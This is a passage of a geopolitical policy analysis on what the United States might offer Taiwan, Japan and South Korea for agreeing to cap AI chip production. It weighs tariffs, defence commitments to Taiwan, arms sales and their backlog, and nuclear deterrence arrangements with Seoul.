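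A cap could also change why Taiwan's chips matter to Washington. With fewer chips being made, Washington would have more reason to protect its supply. But if it had agreed to the cap because it feared rapid AI progress, it would worry less about losing new AI chips and more about China capturing the factories and ignoring the limit. It could respond by defending Taiwan or by planning to disable the plants. Taipei would have to judge how the cap affected its safety without knowing which response Washington would choose.

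### Tariffs and protection as levers

Lutnick used both US protection and tariffs as leverage in January 2026. He told CNBC that Taiwanese companies had made their investment pledge because Trump is "vital to protecting them", according to The Star's *Lutnick warns Taipei to keep Trump ‘happy’* (2026). In the same interview he spoke of a 100% tariff. Newsmax reports this as a warning of what would happen if production did not move, while DW reports it as what Taiwan would have faced without the deal.

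Washington's leverage seems to have come from tariffs. The January and February terms specify tariff rates, quotas and ways to reimpose tariffs, while no published term makes American protection depend on chips. When Taiwanese reporters asked Kung whether the negotiations had considered a possible Chinese attack, he talked about supply chain resilience. Taiwan also refused the 50-50 split after Lutnick had invoked American protection, and later accepted pledges with a clear commercial return.

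Still, fear of losing protection may have made Taipei more willing to settle, and neither government would have much reason to say so. Tien Wu, chief operating officer of the packaging company ASE, told a trade show in September 2026 that making chips abroad was politically right and added, "I don't think we have a choice" (The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles*, 2026). He could have had tariffs, American protection or customers' demands in mind.

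Tariff threats also have weaknesses. On 9 September 2026 Trump said that Taiwan should pay 100%, 200% or 50%, "whatever", to sell chips in the United States. A deputy head of Taiwan's science council replied that Trump often says such things and that Taiwan would listen and keep working, though he soon corrected himself and stressed the importance of relations with Washington, according to 謝 (2026), in *川普要課台灣晶片重稅？*. By late November Washington had still not announced the broad chip tariffs it had been preparing, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. Taiwan had already secured terms under which, Cheng said, its chips would enter duty-free within the quotas and face a tariff of at most 15% above them, whatever rate Washington chose, according to 聯合新聞網's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*.

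Tariffs would also work differently for a cap on production. A company can avoid a chip tariff by building in the United States, which is what Lutnick wants. To enforce a cap, Washington would have to tax chips made beyond the limit wherever they were made, and TSMC could still sell them to buyers in other countries. Washington could instead threaten tariffs on all Taiwanese chips unless Taipei agreed to the cap, but American data centre operators would pay much of the cost and their foreign competitors would not.

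## Could a clearer promise to defend Taiwan be part of the price?

Taiwan is the only one of the four producers without a defence treaty, so it has the most to gain from an American promise. A later administration that wanted a chip cap could promise that the United States would fight if China attacked, a question Lutnick left open. The value of that promise would depend on how much it added to the commitments Taiwan already has.

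### What the United States has promised

The US *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979) makes it American policy to treat any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, as a threat to peace and "of grave concern to the United States". Washington must make defensive arms available to Taiwan and keep the capacity to resist force or coercion that would endanger the island's security or its "social or economic system", but the Act does not require it to use that capacity. If a threat arises, the president must inform Congress, and together they decide on "appropriate action". The Cato Institute's *How Washington's Move toward Strategic Clarity on Taiwan Creates New Risks* notes that the defence treaty that ended in 1980 went further and committed Washington to defend Taiwan.

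Under the Taiwan Relations Act, the president and Congress must choose Taiwan's weapons "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan", which leaves no obvious room for offering Taipei arms in exchange for a cap on chip production. The Act also defines Taiwan as the main island and the Pescadores, without naming Kinmen and Matsu, small islands that Taipei holds just off the Chinese coast. Washington would have to decide whether an explicit promise to fight covered those islands.

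The Six Assurances date from 1982, when President Reagan was negotiating with Beijing over American arms sales. According to the Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026), the American representative in Taipei told President Chiang Ching-kuo that July what Washington had not conceded. It had not agreed to:

- set a date for ending arms sales to Taiwan
- consult Beijing about those sales
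- mediate between Taipei and Beijing
- revise the Taiwan Relations Act
- take a position on sovereignty over Taiwan

None of the six assurances mentions defending Taiwan. In the sixth, Washington promised never to press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing. Only that one concerns the future in the original cable, which Washington kept classified until 2020, and the other two official versions differ on how many do. Since 2017 Congress has referred to the assurances in 11 laws without settling how far they bind later presidents.

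The sixth assurance could complicate a cap that included China. If Washington asked Taipei to accept limits it had worked out with Beijing, Taiwanese critics could say it was pressuring Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing. American officials could reply that the cap concerned an industry, not the island's status. That reply would be weaker under Scher and colleagues' draft, which would give Beijing a say over TSMC's output.

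Neither text says whether American forces would fight, and the United States has made a practice of leaving the question open. ChinaTalk defines this practice, known as strategic ambiguity, as Washington declining to commit to Taipei that it would respond with force or to Beijing that it would not. No statute or executive order establishes the practice, though presidents since Nixon have broadly followed it. The practice also leaves open what kind of attack would bring a response and what the response would be. Small Wars Journal's *From Ambiguity to Flexibility* (2025) criticizes the usual debate for reducing the possible responses to war or inaction.

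### What presidents have said since 2021

President Joe Biden indicated four times that the United States would defend Taiwan, and each time officials said US policy had not changed. Trump has refused to say whether the United States would defend it.

| Date | What the president said | How officials qualified it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Biden named Taiwan alongside NATO, Japan and South Korea when he spoke of responding to an attack | Policy had not changed |
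| October 2021 | Biden: "Yes, we have a commitment to do that" | Policy had not changed |
| May 2022 | Biden answered "yes" when asked if he would get involved militarily | Policy had not changed |
| September 2022 | Biden said US forces would defend Taiwan against an "unprecedented attack" | Policy had not changed |
| February 2025 | Trump said he never comments on the question | No correction needed |
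| May 2026 | Trump said he was the only person who knew the answer | Secretary of State Marco Rubio called policy "unchanged" |

Biden's October 2021 claim went beyond the Taiwan Relations Act. After his May 2022 answer, the White House said the United States would keep supplying arms and would not comment on what else it might do (Benson 2022, *Why it makes sense for the U.S. to not commit*). RUSI's *US Policy on Taiwan and the Perils of 'Strategic Ambiguity'* contends that Biden and his staff choreographed the statements and corrections to warn China without abandoning ambiguity, but he may simply have said what he thought. Either way, his statements were still evidence of what he was inclined to do as commander-in-chief, even after the corrections.

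Trump made his May 2026 remark on the flight home from Beijing. Xi had asked him directly whether he would defend Taiwan, and Trump told reporters he had answered, "I don't talk about that" (Mediaite, *Trump Plays Coy When Asked About US Policy on Taiwan*). Rubio added that any Chinese attempt to take the island by force "would be a terrible mistake", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Refuses to Commit to Defending Taiwan After Xi Raises It*. The two leaders did not discuss Taiwan in detail at their September summit (Chew, 2026, *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*). In November, China's state news agency reported that Trump had told Xi the United States does not support Taiwanese independence (Outlook India, 2026, *Trump Xi Taiwan*). American officials have said this for decades, and it leaves open whether the United States would defend Taiwan.

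### Restraining Taipei as well as Beijing

Ambiguity should discourage China from attacking, because the United States might fight. It should also discourage Taiwan from declaring formal independence, which Beijing has threatened to answer with force, because Taiwan cannot count on American help. A clearer promise could create what economists call moral hazard, in which people take more risks because someone else will bear part of the losses. *Public Opinion, Foreign Policy, and the Security Balance in the Taiwan Strait* (Benson and Niou, 2005) brings Taiwanese public opinion into the analysis of this balance. Taiwan's voters choose its leaders, so an American promise could affect how much risk they are willing to vote for.

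A hypothetical example shows how US policy can both deter China and restrain Taiwan. Suppose China would attack if it put the chance of American intervention below 40%, and Taiwan would declare independence if it put that chance above 80%. If both governments think the chance is 60%, neither acts. An unconditional promise that raised the figure to 95% would still deter China, but Taiwan would then declare independence. A public refusal to fight would invite an attack. If China's forces grew until it would attack at any figure below 85%, no single estimate could restrain both governments.

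A conditional promise avoids this problem. Washington could say that it would fight if China attacked without provocation, but not if Taiwan had declared independence first. China would then expect intervention as long as Taiwan kept to the status quo, and Taiwan would expect to lose protection if it did not. But it is hard to decide what counts as provocation, since Beijing might claim that almost anything does.

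*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, a more recent formal model, shows that ambiguity can work better than either a promise or a refusal. It assumes that neither China nor Taiwan can reliably estimate the probability of American intervention, and that each prepares for its own worst case. China behaves as if the United States would fight, and Taiwan as if it would not, so Taiwan keeps spending on its own defence. The result depends on both governments being cautious. If Chinese leaders assumed instead that Washington would stay out, the same ambiguity would encourage them.

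Benson's *Constructing International Security* begins with the British foreign minister Edward Grey, who in July 1914 refused to promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral or to promise Russia and France that it would support them. Many people have since blamed vague commitments like his for wars.

President George W. Bush made a clear commitment in 2001, when he announced that the United States would do whatever it took to defend Taiwan. The Washington Examiner's *Games Countries Play* (2001) defended him with a three-round game in which Washington announces what it will do, China decides whether to attack, and Washington decides whether to fight. Clear commitment does well in this game, but Taiwan has no move in it, so the game leaves out the second reason for ambiguity.

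That second reason may matter less today. Taiwanese voters clearly and consistently prefer the status quo, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026). RSIS (2021), a Singaporean school of international studies, noted that President Tsai Ing-wen avoided risky moves towards independence while Biden was making his early statements. Lower defence spending is probably the more realistic danger.

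### The case for clarity and the replies to it

Richard Haass and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, revived the debate in 2020 with an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They wanted Washington to state that it would respond to any Chinese use of force against Taiwan. They argued that China had grown too powerful for ambiguity to keep deterring an attack. Turpin (2026) develops this premise in *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait*. In 1982 China was a weak partner against the Soviet Union and could not have crossed the Strait in force. It now has the world's largest navy and regularly rehearses attacking or isolating Taiwan.

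A statement would not give the United States more ships or missiles. RUSI's *Why 'Strategic Ambiguity' Trumps 'Strategic Clarity' on Taiwan* reports that some critics call clarity militarily unsound because American forces fare so badly in wargames. Turpin accepts that a statement is not enough and also wants more forces in the region and joint planning with Taiwan's military. Jennifer Kavanagh, writing for the American think tank Brookings (2026), starts from the same shift in military power but recommends an explicit policy of not intervening, because she thinks the losses from a war would be too great for an interest that is not vital. China's growing strength therefore supports either kind of clarity only if one already knows how much Taiwan is worth to the United States.

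Haass and Sacks also argued that doubt about American intentions could lead Beijing to miscalculate. Turpin agrees, because he thinks Chinese leaders would attack only if they concluded that Washington was unwilling or unable to stop them. But an article published by the Hudson Institute, another American think tank, claims that every Chinese leader from Mao Zedong to Xi has firmly believed the United States would fight. The article uses this claim to argue that ambiguity is a delusion, but the claim also weakens the case for clarity, because Beijing would learn little from an announcement if it already expects intervention.

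Xi's question to Trump in May 2026 suggests that he was not certain the United States would defend Taiwan, although he may have been testing Trump or inviting him to rule intervention out. Chinese commanders probably plan for American intervention in any case, but Xi has to judge whether a particular president would intervene. A clearer promise would add most under a president whose resolve Beijing doubted, but Beijing would then have reason to doubt his promise too.

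The third premise is that a promise can fit within the "One China" policy, under which Washington recognises the government in Beijing and acknowledges its claim to Taiwan without endorsing it. Haass and Sacks proposed repeating that policy in the same announcement as the promise. But according to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Beijing would probably still see the promise as a decisive step towards recognising Taiwan as an independent country, which could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

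Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that a threat deters only if the other side believes it can avoid the punishment by holding back. If Chinese leaders thought the United States would support Taiwan's permanent separation whatever they did, a threat to fight would give them less reason to wait. Washington therefore has to combine its threats with assurances that it does not support independence and would accept a peaceful settlement. Four of five papers that Brookings commissioned in 2026 also describe some benefit in reassuring Beijing that Washington is open to any peaceful resolution. By this argument, the United States could still make Taipei a clearer promise, but it would also need to reassure Beijing. Taipei might feel that this reassurance took back part of what it had been promised for agreeing to limit chip production.

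Even a clear promise would not cover most of the pressure Taiwan faces. The Heritage Foundation's *Should the USA Maintain Its Policy of Strategic Ambiguity Towards Taiwan?* argues that clarity helps only against an attack or perhaps a blockade, not against daily harassment such as drone flights and cyberattacks. If Washington promised to respond to harassment and then did nothing, the whole commitment would look weaker, but leaving harassment out of the promise would encourage Beijing to do more of it.

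### Which form of promise could count as payment?

Washington could make its commitment clearer in several ways. The table ranks four of them by their value to Taipei.

| Form | Who must approve it | How it can end | Value as payment for a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Defence treaty | The president and two-thirds of senators voting | The president gives notice under its terms | High, though treaties rarely require the use of force |
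| 2. Advance authority to use force | Both chambers of Congress and the president | Congress repeals it or lets it expire | Moderate: it lets a president fight but does not oblige one to |
| 3. Presidential statement | The president alone | Any president can retract or reinterpret it | Low |
| 4. Non-binding resolution of Congress | Both chambers of Congress | Later governments can ignore it | Very low unless joined to another form |

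This is almost the reverse of the order in which Washington could most easily deliver them. A treaty would need broad support in the Senate, and the United States would be signing it with a government it does not recognise. If the Lowy Institute's article is right about how Beijing would react to a statement, a treaty would be even more dangerous. A treaty might also disappoint Taipei if its wording left Washington as free to choose its response as the treaties with Japan and South Korea do.

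Congress could authorise the president in advance to defend Taiwan, as it did in January 1955, when it allowed President Dwight Eisenhower to use American forces to protect Taiwan and the Pescadores. It repealed that resolution in 1974. A new one could save days in a crisis, because the president would not have to wait for the joint decision with Congress that the Taiwan Relations Act calls for. It would help Taipei a good deal, but only if the president wanted to fight.

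The presidential statement ranks above a non-binding resolution because the president commands the armed forces. Haass and Sacks would have backed theirs with an executive order, but a later president could revoke the order as easily as the statement. Biden's experience suggests that Taipei should at least insist on a prepared text that officials would not correct the next day. A resolution passed by large majorities of both parties could help the statement survive a change of president.

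Taipei might also want protection from a deal that Washington and Beijing make without it. The proposed Six Assurances to Taiwan Act would let Congress review US attempts to end arms sales, to mediate over sovereignty or to press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill does not promise that the US would fight for Taiwan. But if Washington were negotiating a cap with China, such a law would address one of Taiwan's most immediate fears, and it would be much easier to pass than a treaty.

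The nearest precedent for offering Taiwan a clearer commitment in exchange for a policy change concerns weapons. Washington wanted Taiwan to adopt an "asymmetric" defence, which relies on large numbers of cheap, mobile weapons. War on the Rocks' *The Counter Intuitive Sensibility of Taiwan's New Defense Strategy* (2021) argues that Taiwan instead chose a strategy meant to raise the chance of American intervention, even though its forces would not last as long. The article suggests that a clear commitment would persuade Taipei to change by easing its fear of abandonment. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) compares the relationship to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would gain by cooperating but each has reason to hold back.

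Under that trade, Taiwan would adopt the defence Washington prefers, which would make the promise easier for American forces to carry out in a war. By contrast, a cap on AI chips would not help those forces reach the island or survive there.

### Would Beijing believe a promise made for chips?

Taiwan's consent to a cap would be a poor reason for the United States to fight a war. In another invented example, that consent is worth $100 billion a year to the United States, and a war over the island would cost it $5 trillion, or fifty years of the benefit. Beijing would therefore expect Washington to fight only if Washington had other reasons to keep China from taking Taiwan.

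Turpin lists several US interests in defending Taiwan, including its position between north-east and south-east Asia, the confidence of other allies and the island's chip industry. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy calls deterring a conflict over Taiwan "a priority" but does not rank the island as a pre-eminent interest, according to The American Conservative. A promise based on these interests would be more believable than one based only on the cap on AI chip production, because the interests would remain if the cap ended or TSMC broke its terms.

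The cap could also give the United States an interest in defending Taiwan, if fear of uncontrolled AI made Washington more anxious to keep Taiwan's factories out of Chinese hands. But a later president who cared less about that danger would not have this reason to fight, even if the promise were still in force.

Beijing might also conclude that if Taiwan could obtain a US promise by making concessions, China could get it withdrawn the same way. Trump called arms sales to Taiwan "negotiating chips" around the time of the May 2026 summit, according to Beyond the Horizon. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post recalls that he once suggested the One China policy meant nothing to the United States unless it could serve as a bargaining chip. If Washington openly offered its guarantee in exchange for a limit on chips, Chinese negotiators could offer a stricter limit of their own in return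 for dropping the guarantee.

*Trump's Taiwan Gamble* argues that deterrence depends on whether an attacker expects to fail or to suffer unacceptable losses, so a transactional approach does not automatically strengthen or weaken it. A guarantee given in exchange for something from Taiwan could therefore deter China if Washington placed enough forces nearby, and even a sincere promise might fail without them.

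Washington could try to keep the guarantee separate from the cap by justifying the guarantee on the basis of American interests and having Taiwan sign the cap as a separate document, much as Nixon and Sato kept their understanding on textiles out of the public terms for Okinawa's return. For the guarantee to deter an attack, Beijing has to know about it, but not about what Taiwan gave in return. The difficulty would be that Taiwanese legislators voting on a cap would want to know what the island was getting for it.

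## Could arms sales and advanced weapons be part of the price?

Weapons might persuade Taiwan's government to accept a chip cap even if it doubted an American promise to defend the island. A later president could retract that promise more easily than recover a missile battery that Taiwanese soldiers already operate. But Taiwan already buys American weapons, and in 2026 President Trump was holding up a large order while he negotiated with China. An offer of arms in return for a chip cap would have to give Taiwan something beyond those existing purchases.

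### How an arms sale works

Taiwan buys most of its major American weapons through Foreign Military Sales, a programme in which the buyer signs an agreement with the US government, which then orders from the manufacturer. US officials decide whether to approve the buyer's request, and usually show a planned sale informally to the responsible committees in Congress several weeks before sending formal notice. For a sale to Taiwan, Congress then has 30 days to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, according to *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, December 2025 Update* (Gomez and O'Connor, 2025). The period is 15 days for Japan, South Korea and NATO members.

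According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales*, Congress has never blocked a sale with such a resolution, though it can pass a law to stop or change a sale at any time before delivery. But this process does not let Congress start a sale if the president never sends the notice.

If Congress does not object, the two governments sign a letter of offer and acceptance, which sets out the payments and delivery schedule. Taiwan's legislature has to fund the purchase, and the manufacturer then builds the weapons, often after filling older orders. Washington notified Congress of one sale of ALTIUS attack and surveillance drones in December 2025, and Taiwan signed the letter in August 2026 (O'Connor, Brown and Bell, *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, October 2026 Update*, 2026).

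Washington can delay the weapons or give its own forces priority until delivery, but after that it could recover them only with Taiwan's cooperation. A later president could still withhold spare parts, ammunition or technicians. An earlier batch of ALTIUS drones reached Taiwan in March 2026 without chargers, reportedly because the chargers contained Chinese components, so American technicians had to travel to the island to service the drones. Still, weapons without American support would lose their usefulness over months or years, not immediately as a retracted promise would.

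### The packages of 2025 and 2026

On 17 December 2025 the Trump administration notified Congress of eight sales to Taiwan worth more than $11 billion, the largest such package ever. HIMARS mobile rocket launchers ($4.05 billion) and 60 howitzers ($4.03 billion) made up nearly three-quarters of the total. Gomez and O'Connor classify about $6.9 billion of the package as asymmetric weapons, which Washington has urged Taiwan to buy.

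News of a second package, worth about $14 billion, emerged in February 2026. Mint's *Taiwan's US arms pipeline is slowing* lists its expected contents as hundreds of Patriot interceptors, nine shorter-range air-defence systems and a command system to link them. Lendon's *How do US arms sales to Taiwan work* reports that Trump called the package a "very good negotiating chip" after his May summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing. CNA's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election* quotes him as saying "bargaining chip" and adds that he was holding the package in "abeyance". Blanchard and Lee (2026) reported on 22 May, in *Taiwan says it has not been told by US*, that Taipei said it had heard nothing from Washington about a delay.

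American officials also gave a practical reason for the delay. The acting navy secretary, Hung Cao, said the Pentagon was making sure it had enough weapons for the war with Iran. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence scholar, also blames production limits for Taiwan's long waits, according to Boston 25 News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet*. The shortage is real, but it does not fully explain why the second package is stuck, because notifying Congress of a sale uses no missiles. On 30 October the administration notified Congress of a sale to Ukraine of 500 Patriot interceptors, the same type that Taiwan wants.

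Lendon seems to be mistaken in writing that Congress has already approved the $14 billion package, since O'Connor and colleagues were still waiting for the formal notice in the autumn. Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026) reports that in August Michael McCaul, a senior Republican congressman, expected Trump to send the package to Congress soon. *140 億美元對台軍售將被延至年底處理* (楊, 2026) relays a later claim from the South China Morning Post, in which an unnamed source said that Trump had considered waiting until late 2028 or January 2029, when his term ends, but that officials and others who favour a hard line on China resisted.

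The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, responded that both parties supported Taiwan. On 17 November, NDTV quoted Deputy Foreign Minister Chen Ming-chi as saying that the result would not affect the timing of the arms decision, which was "very much up to" Trump. Chen added that Taiwan had an "urgent need" for the weapons and that Washington might approve them in smaller packages. Other officials in Taipei thought the decision could be delayed until 2027.

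Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Fakti's *Expert*, Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, afterwards expected no announcement for at least a month. Washington had announced no decision by early December. The Straits Times' *US says Taiwan must be able to exercise its democracy* reports that the State Department urged Beijing on 1 December to stop its military pressure on the island, but it mentions no approval of the package.

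### The delivery backlog

At the end of October 2026, Taiwan was still waiting for all or part of arms sales worth $30.16 billion. The total was $440 million higher than in September only because O'Connor and colleagues at the Taiwan Security Monitor, a George Mason University research project, had restored two Stinger missile sales that they had wrongly counted as complete.

The total overstates the value of what manufacturers still have to deliver. Taiwan Security Monitor's *Arms Sales Backlog* (2026) explains that each sale counts at full value until the last item arrives, and that the values given to Congress are usually upper limits. The total excludes the $14 billion package.

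| Weapon | Year of sale | Value | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavyweight torpedoes (first order) | 2017 | $250 million | Taiwan's defence ministry lists the order as delayed |
| F-16 fighters | 2019 | $8 billion | Five of 66 had arrived by mid-November |
| Harpoon coastal defence system | 2020 | $2.37 billion | Taiwan expects the first batch of missiles by the end of 2026 |
| HIMARS rocket launchers (third order) | 2025 | $4.05 billion | Taiwan's apparent contract runs to December 2032 |
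| Paladin howitzers | 2025 | $4.03 billion | Taiwanese press expects deliveries to start in 2030 |

Taiwan's defence ministry describes only three of its American orders as delayed and considers the other 21 on schedule, but the schedules can be long. Taiwan waited 81 months for 108 Abrams tanks but only 21 months for 291 small drones. The newest Patriot interceptor takes about 24 months to make, and its rocket motor about 30. If Trump approved the second package in January 2027 and production began immediately, the first interceptors might arrive in mid-2029.

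A chip cap would start to cost Taiwan income well before the weapons arrived. Washington could offer earlier deliveries, but it would have to take weapons from its own forces or other buyers. That sacrifice would make the offer more convincing than a new notice to Congress of a planned arms sale. Washington could also link each year's deliveries to that year's compliance with the cap, so that neither side had to meet all its commitments first. But this would give Beijing years to press for a halt to the deliveries.

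### What an arms offer would add

Taiwan pays for these weapons, so their value as an inducement is the value of the protection they provide minus their price. The earlier rule for accepting a cap gives a rough way to estimate it. Suppose the $14 billion package lowered Taiwan's yearly risk of a lost war by half a percentage point for ten years, whether or not American forces came to help. If losing the war would cost $2,000 billion, that reduction is worth $10 billion a year, or $8.6 billion after subtracting the weapons' price of $1.4 billion a year. In the same example, the cap cost Taiwan $30 billion a year, so the weapons would make up for less than a third of it. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

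Even that is too high if Taiwan would probably get the weapons anyway. If Taipei thought it had a 90% chance of eventual approval without a chip deal, guaranteed approval would add only a tenth of the benefit, or about $0.9 billion a year. At 30%, it would add about $6 billion a year. By stalling the package, Washington has made its release more valuable to Taiwan and could ask for more in return.

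The delay also gives Taiwan a reason to distrust a later offer. Trump put the package on hold only three months after the February 2026 trade agreement, which included a clause on easing defence trade. Taiwan would want a chip deal to name the weapons and the delivery dates. But openly trading missiles for a limit on chip production would invite a dispute in Congress, because the Taiwan Relations Act requires arms sales to be based only on Taiwan's needs.

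### Arms for Taipei or restraint for Beijing

A global cap would need the consent of both Taipei and Beijing, which want opposite decisions on the same weapons. O'Connor and colleagues cite one press report that Beijing threatened to cancel the September summit if Washington approved new arms for Taiwan, and another that Xi planned to ask Trump to pause deliveries from existing sales as well. If Trump agreed to such a pause, the backlog of undelivered weapons would also become open to bargaining.

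Washington could release the $14 billion arms package to help win Taiwan's consent to a cap or withhold it to help win China's, but it could not do both. It might try to get China's signature first and approve the weapons later, but Beijing would expect this and ask for a lasting commitment. Nixon faced a similar choice over Taiwan's textile exports in 1971 and put his secret talks with Beijing first.

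At a meeting in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan and called for closer coordination on AI safety, according to Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). Reuters does not suggest that he made one depend on the other. He could do so in talks on a chip production cap, much as China broke off nuclear arms-control talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. If China stayed outside the cap, the United States could arm Taiwan more freely, because it would not risk losing China's participation.

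As long as China was part of the bargain, Taipei would have reason to suspect that any late shipment was a favour to Beijing. The first two F-16s spent most of September 2026 in Hawaii and reached Taiwan eight days after Trump met Xi in Washington. O'Connor and colleagues blame maintenance and weather for the delay and do not think the administration held the aircraft back. A Taiwanese government that had given up chip income for such deliveries might find that explanation harder to believe.

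### What could Japan and South Korea gain?

Permission to buy more American weapons would be worth little to Japan or South Korea, because both can already buy most of the conventional weapons that the United States exports. Both fly the F-35, the most advanced fighter America sells abroad. Japan has also ordered Tomahawk cruise missiles and makes Patriot interceptors under licence. South Korea builds its own tanks, howitzers and ballistic missiles, and has developed a fighter, the KF-21.

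Washington could offer both allies more control over the weapons they have. The KF-21 fighter uses an American-designed engine, so South Korea needs US permission to export the aircraft. Advance permission would help its manufacturers find buyers. Washington could also share the software and designs that would let both allies modify American weapons themselves. It could help with technology it shares with very few countries, such as the reactors for the nuclear-powered submarines that South Korea wants.

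Co-production, in which an ally's factories make American weapons, could bring earlier deliveries and skilled jobs. But the United States is short of interceptors and would gain from more factories, so it might agree to co-production without asking for a chip cap. The contracts would go to defence companies such as Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Hanwha, which might lobby for the deal, but Tokyo Electron and SK Hynix would still lose sales.

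### Do weapons buy cooperation?

The study *Bang for the Buck* compares American military aid with how far recipients cooperated with the United States between 1990 and 2004. With limited exceptions, countries that received more aid cooperated less, a pattern the study calls "reverse leverage". A likely reason is that Washington gives the most aid to governments whose help it badly needs, and those governments know they can refuse other requests without losing it.

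Washington may also increase aid to governments that are already becoming difficult, which would produce the same pattern even if the aid did not cause it. The study uses several statistical models to address this, but they can't rule it out completely. It also covers aid rather than sales, and a government that pays for its weapons may feel even less obliged to give something in return.

*Arms for influence* uses case studies of American arms sales, which are closer to what Taiwan would be offered. It finds that the sales gave Washington no leverage and instead gave weaker partners chances to influence Washington. This influence, which the article calls "loyalty coercion", depends more on rhetoric and symbols than on military or economic strength. Taiwan has some of it. Before Xi's September visit, four Republicans publicly urged the administration to release more than $15 billion in stalled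 security assistance for the island. But the $14 billion package remained on hold, so such appeals have limits.

The Cato Institute also sees reverse leverage in the Middle East, where Washington keeps selling weapons partly because it fears its partners will turn to Russia or China. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* calls for closer scrutiny of this argument for arms sales. Taiwan could hardly threaten to buy from China, and few countries besides the United States will sell it major weapons. It depends more on American suppliers than most of the buyers in this debate do, so an offer of arms might influence it more.

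Taiwan's leverage comes mainly from its chips. In September a senior Taiwanese diplomat argued that arming the island served American interests partly because Taiwan supplies the world with semiconductors, according to AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Under a cap, Taiwan would supply fewer chips than it could, which might weaken that argument. But Washington would need Taiwan's continued consent, so Taipei could ask for another arms package each time the cap came up for renewal.

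## What nuclear terms could South Korea and Japan ask for?

South Korea and Japan can already buy most American weapons, but neither can deter a nuclear attack without the United States. The United States promises to defend both with its own nuclear weapons if necessary, a policy called extended nuclear deterrence or the nuclear umbrella. Both countries could ask for a firmer promise in return for consenting to a cap on AI chip production. South Korea could also ask for permission to enrich uranium and reprocess used reactor fuel, which would bring it closer to the ability to build a bomb.

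### How the umbrella works and why allies doubt it

The US nuclear umbrella deters an attack if the attacker expects to lose more than it gains. In a hypothetical example, North Korea would gain 10 by attacking the South and lose 200 if the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons. North Korea would then expect a net loss from attacking if it put the chance of retaliation above 5%.

The doubt is whether an American president would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea after an attack on Seoul. If North Korea could destroy an American city in reply, millions of Americans might die. In *The Future of Extended Deterrence with South Korea*, Hersman (2026) attributes the doubt partly to North Korea's increasingly reliable long-range missiles. China has been able to strike American cities for decades, but its arsenal is now growing fast. Some allies also fear that US forces are too thinly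 spread to deter China, Russia and North Korea together.

Recent American statements have not settled the matter. Sohn (2026) points out in *Redesigning Extended Deterrence in the Third Nuclear Age* that the 2026 US National Defense Strategy omits the term "extended deterrence." Yet two months earlier, the White House had reaffirmed that it would defend South Korea with all its capabilities, including nuclear ones.

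Sohn, following former Pentagon official Brad Roberts, distinguishes between a deterrent that is sufficient and one that satisfies the ally. In the invented example, American officials might think a 30% chance of retaliation is ample because it is six times what deterrence requires, while South Koreans might focus on the 70% chance that the United States would not retaliate. Nuclear terms could therefore be very valuable to South Korea even if they had no effect on North Korea.

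### The Washington Declaration

In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea could quickly acquire nuclear weapons using its own technology, according to APLN's *The Washington Declaration Fails to Address Seoul's Nuclear Concerns*. On 26 April he and President Biden issued the *Washington Declaration* (White House, 2023). In it, Biden promised to "make every effort to consult" Seoul on any possible use of nuclear weapons on the Korean Peninsula. The two militaries would plan how South Korean conventional forces could support American nuclear operations, and a US submarine armed with nuclear missiles would visit South Korea.

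The declaration also created the Nuclear Consultative Group, in which officials from both countries discuss nuclear planning. Aju Business Daily reported that the group would meet four times a year at the assistant secretary level. It first met in July 2023 and held its fourth meeting in January 2025, so it met about half as often as planned.

In return, Yoon expressed full confidence in the American nuclear umbrella and reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT and to its civil nuclear agreement with Washington. KEI, a Washington institute that studies Korea, says each side gave the other assurances. This is the clearest recent case of an American ally receiving nuclear reassurance while pledging nuclear restraint.

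Neither side gave up much. South Korea had belonged to the NPT since 1975, so it lost no income when Yoon repeated its obligations. Washington kept control of its nuclear weapons. A US official told reporters that the new group would differ fundamentally from NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, according to The Korea Times' *Washington Declaration will help deter NK threat but not 'nuclear sharing' agreement* (2023). Some NATO members host American nuclear bombs that their own aircraft would carry in a war, but Seoul obtained no such arrangement. Sohn adds that Washington alone still plans which targets to strike, in what order and when.

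### Enrichment, reprocessing and latency

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors. Enrichment plants raise that share by removing the other isotopes, and most of the work comes early, when there is the most unwanted uranium to remove. The table tracks the uranium needed to make one kilogram of weapons material, using the standard formula for separation work and assuming the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

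| Material | Share of uranium-235 | Kilograms left | Work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | 218 | None |
| Typical power reactor fuel | 4% | 24 | 66% |
| Upper limit for South Korea's planned submarine fuel | 20% | 4.6 | 90% |
| Typical weapons material | 90% | 1 | 100% |

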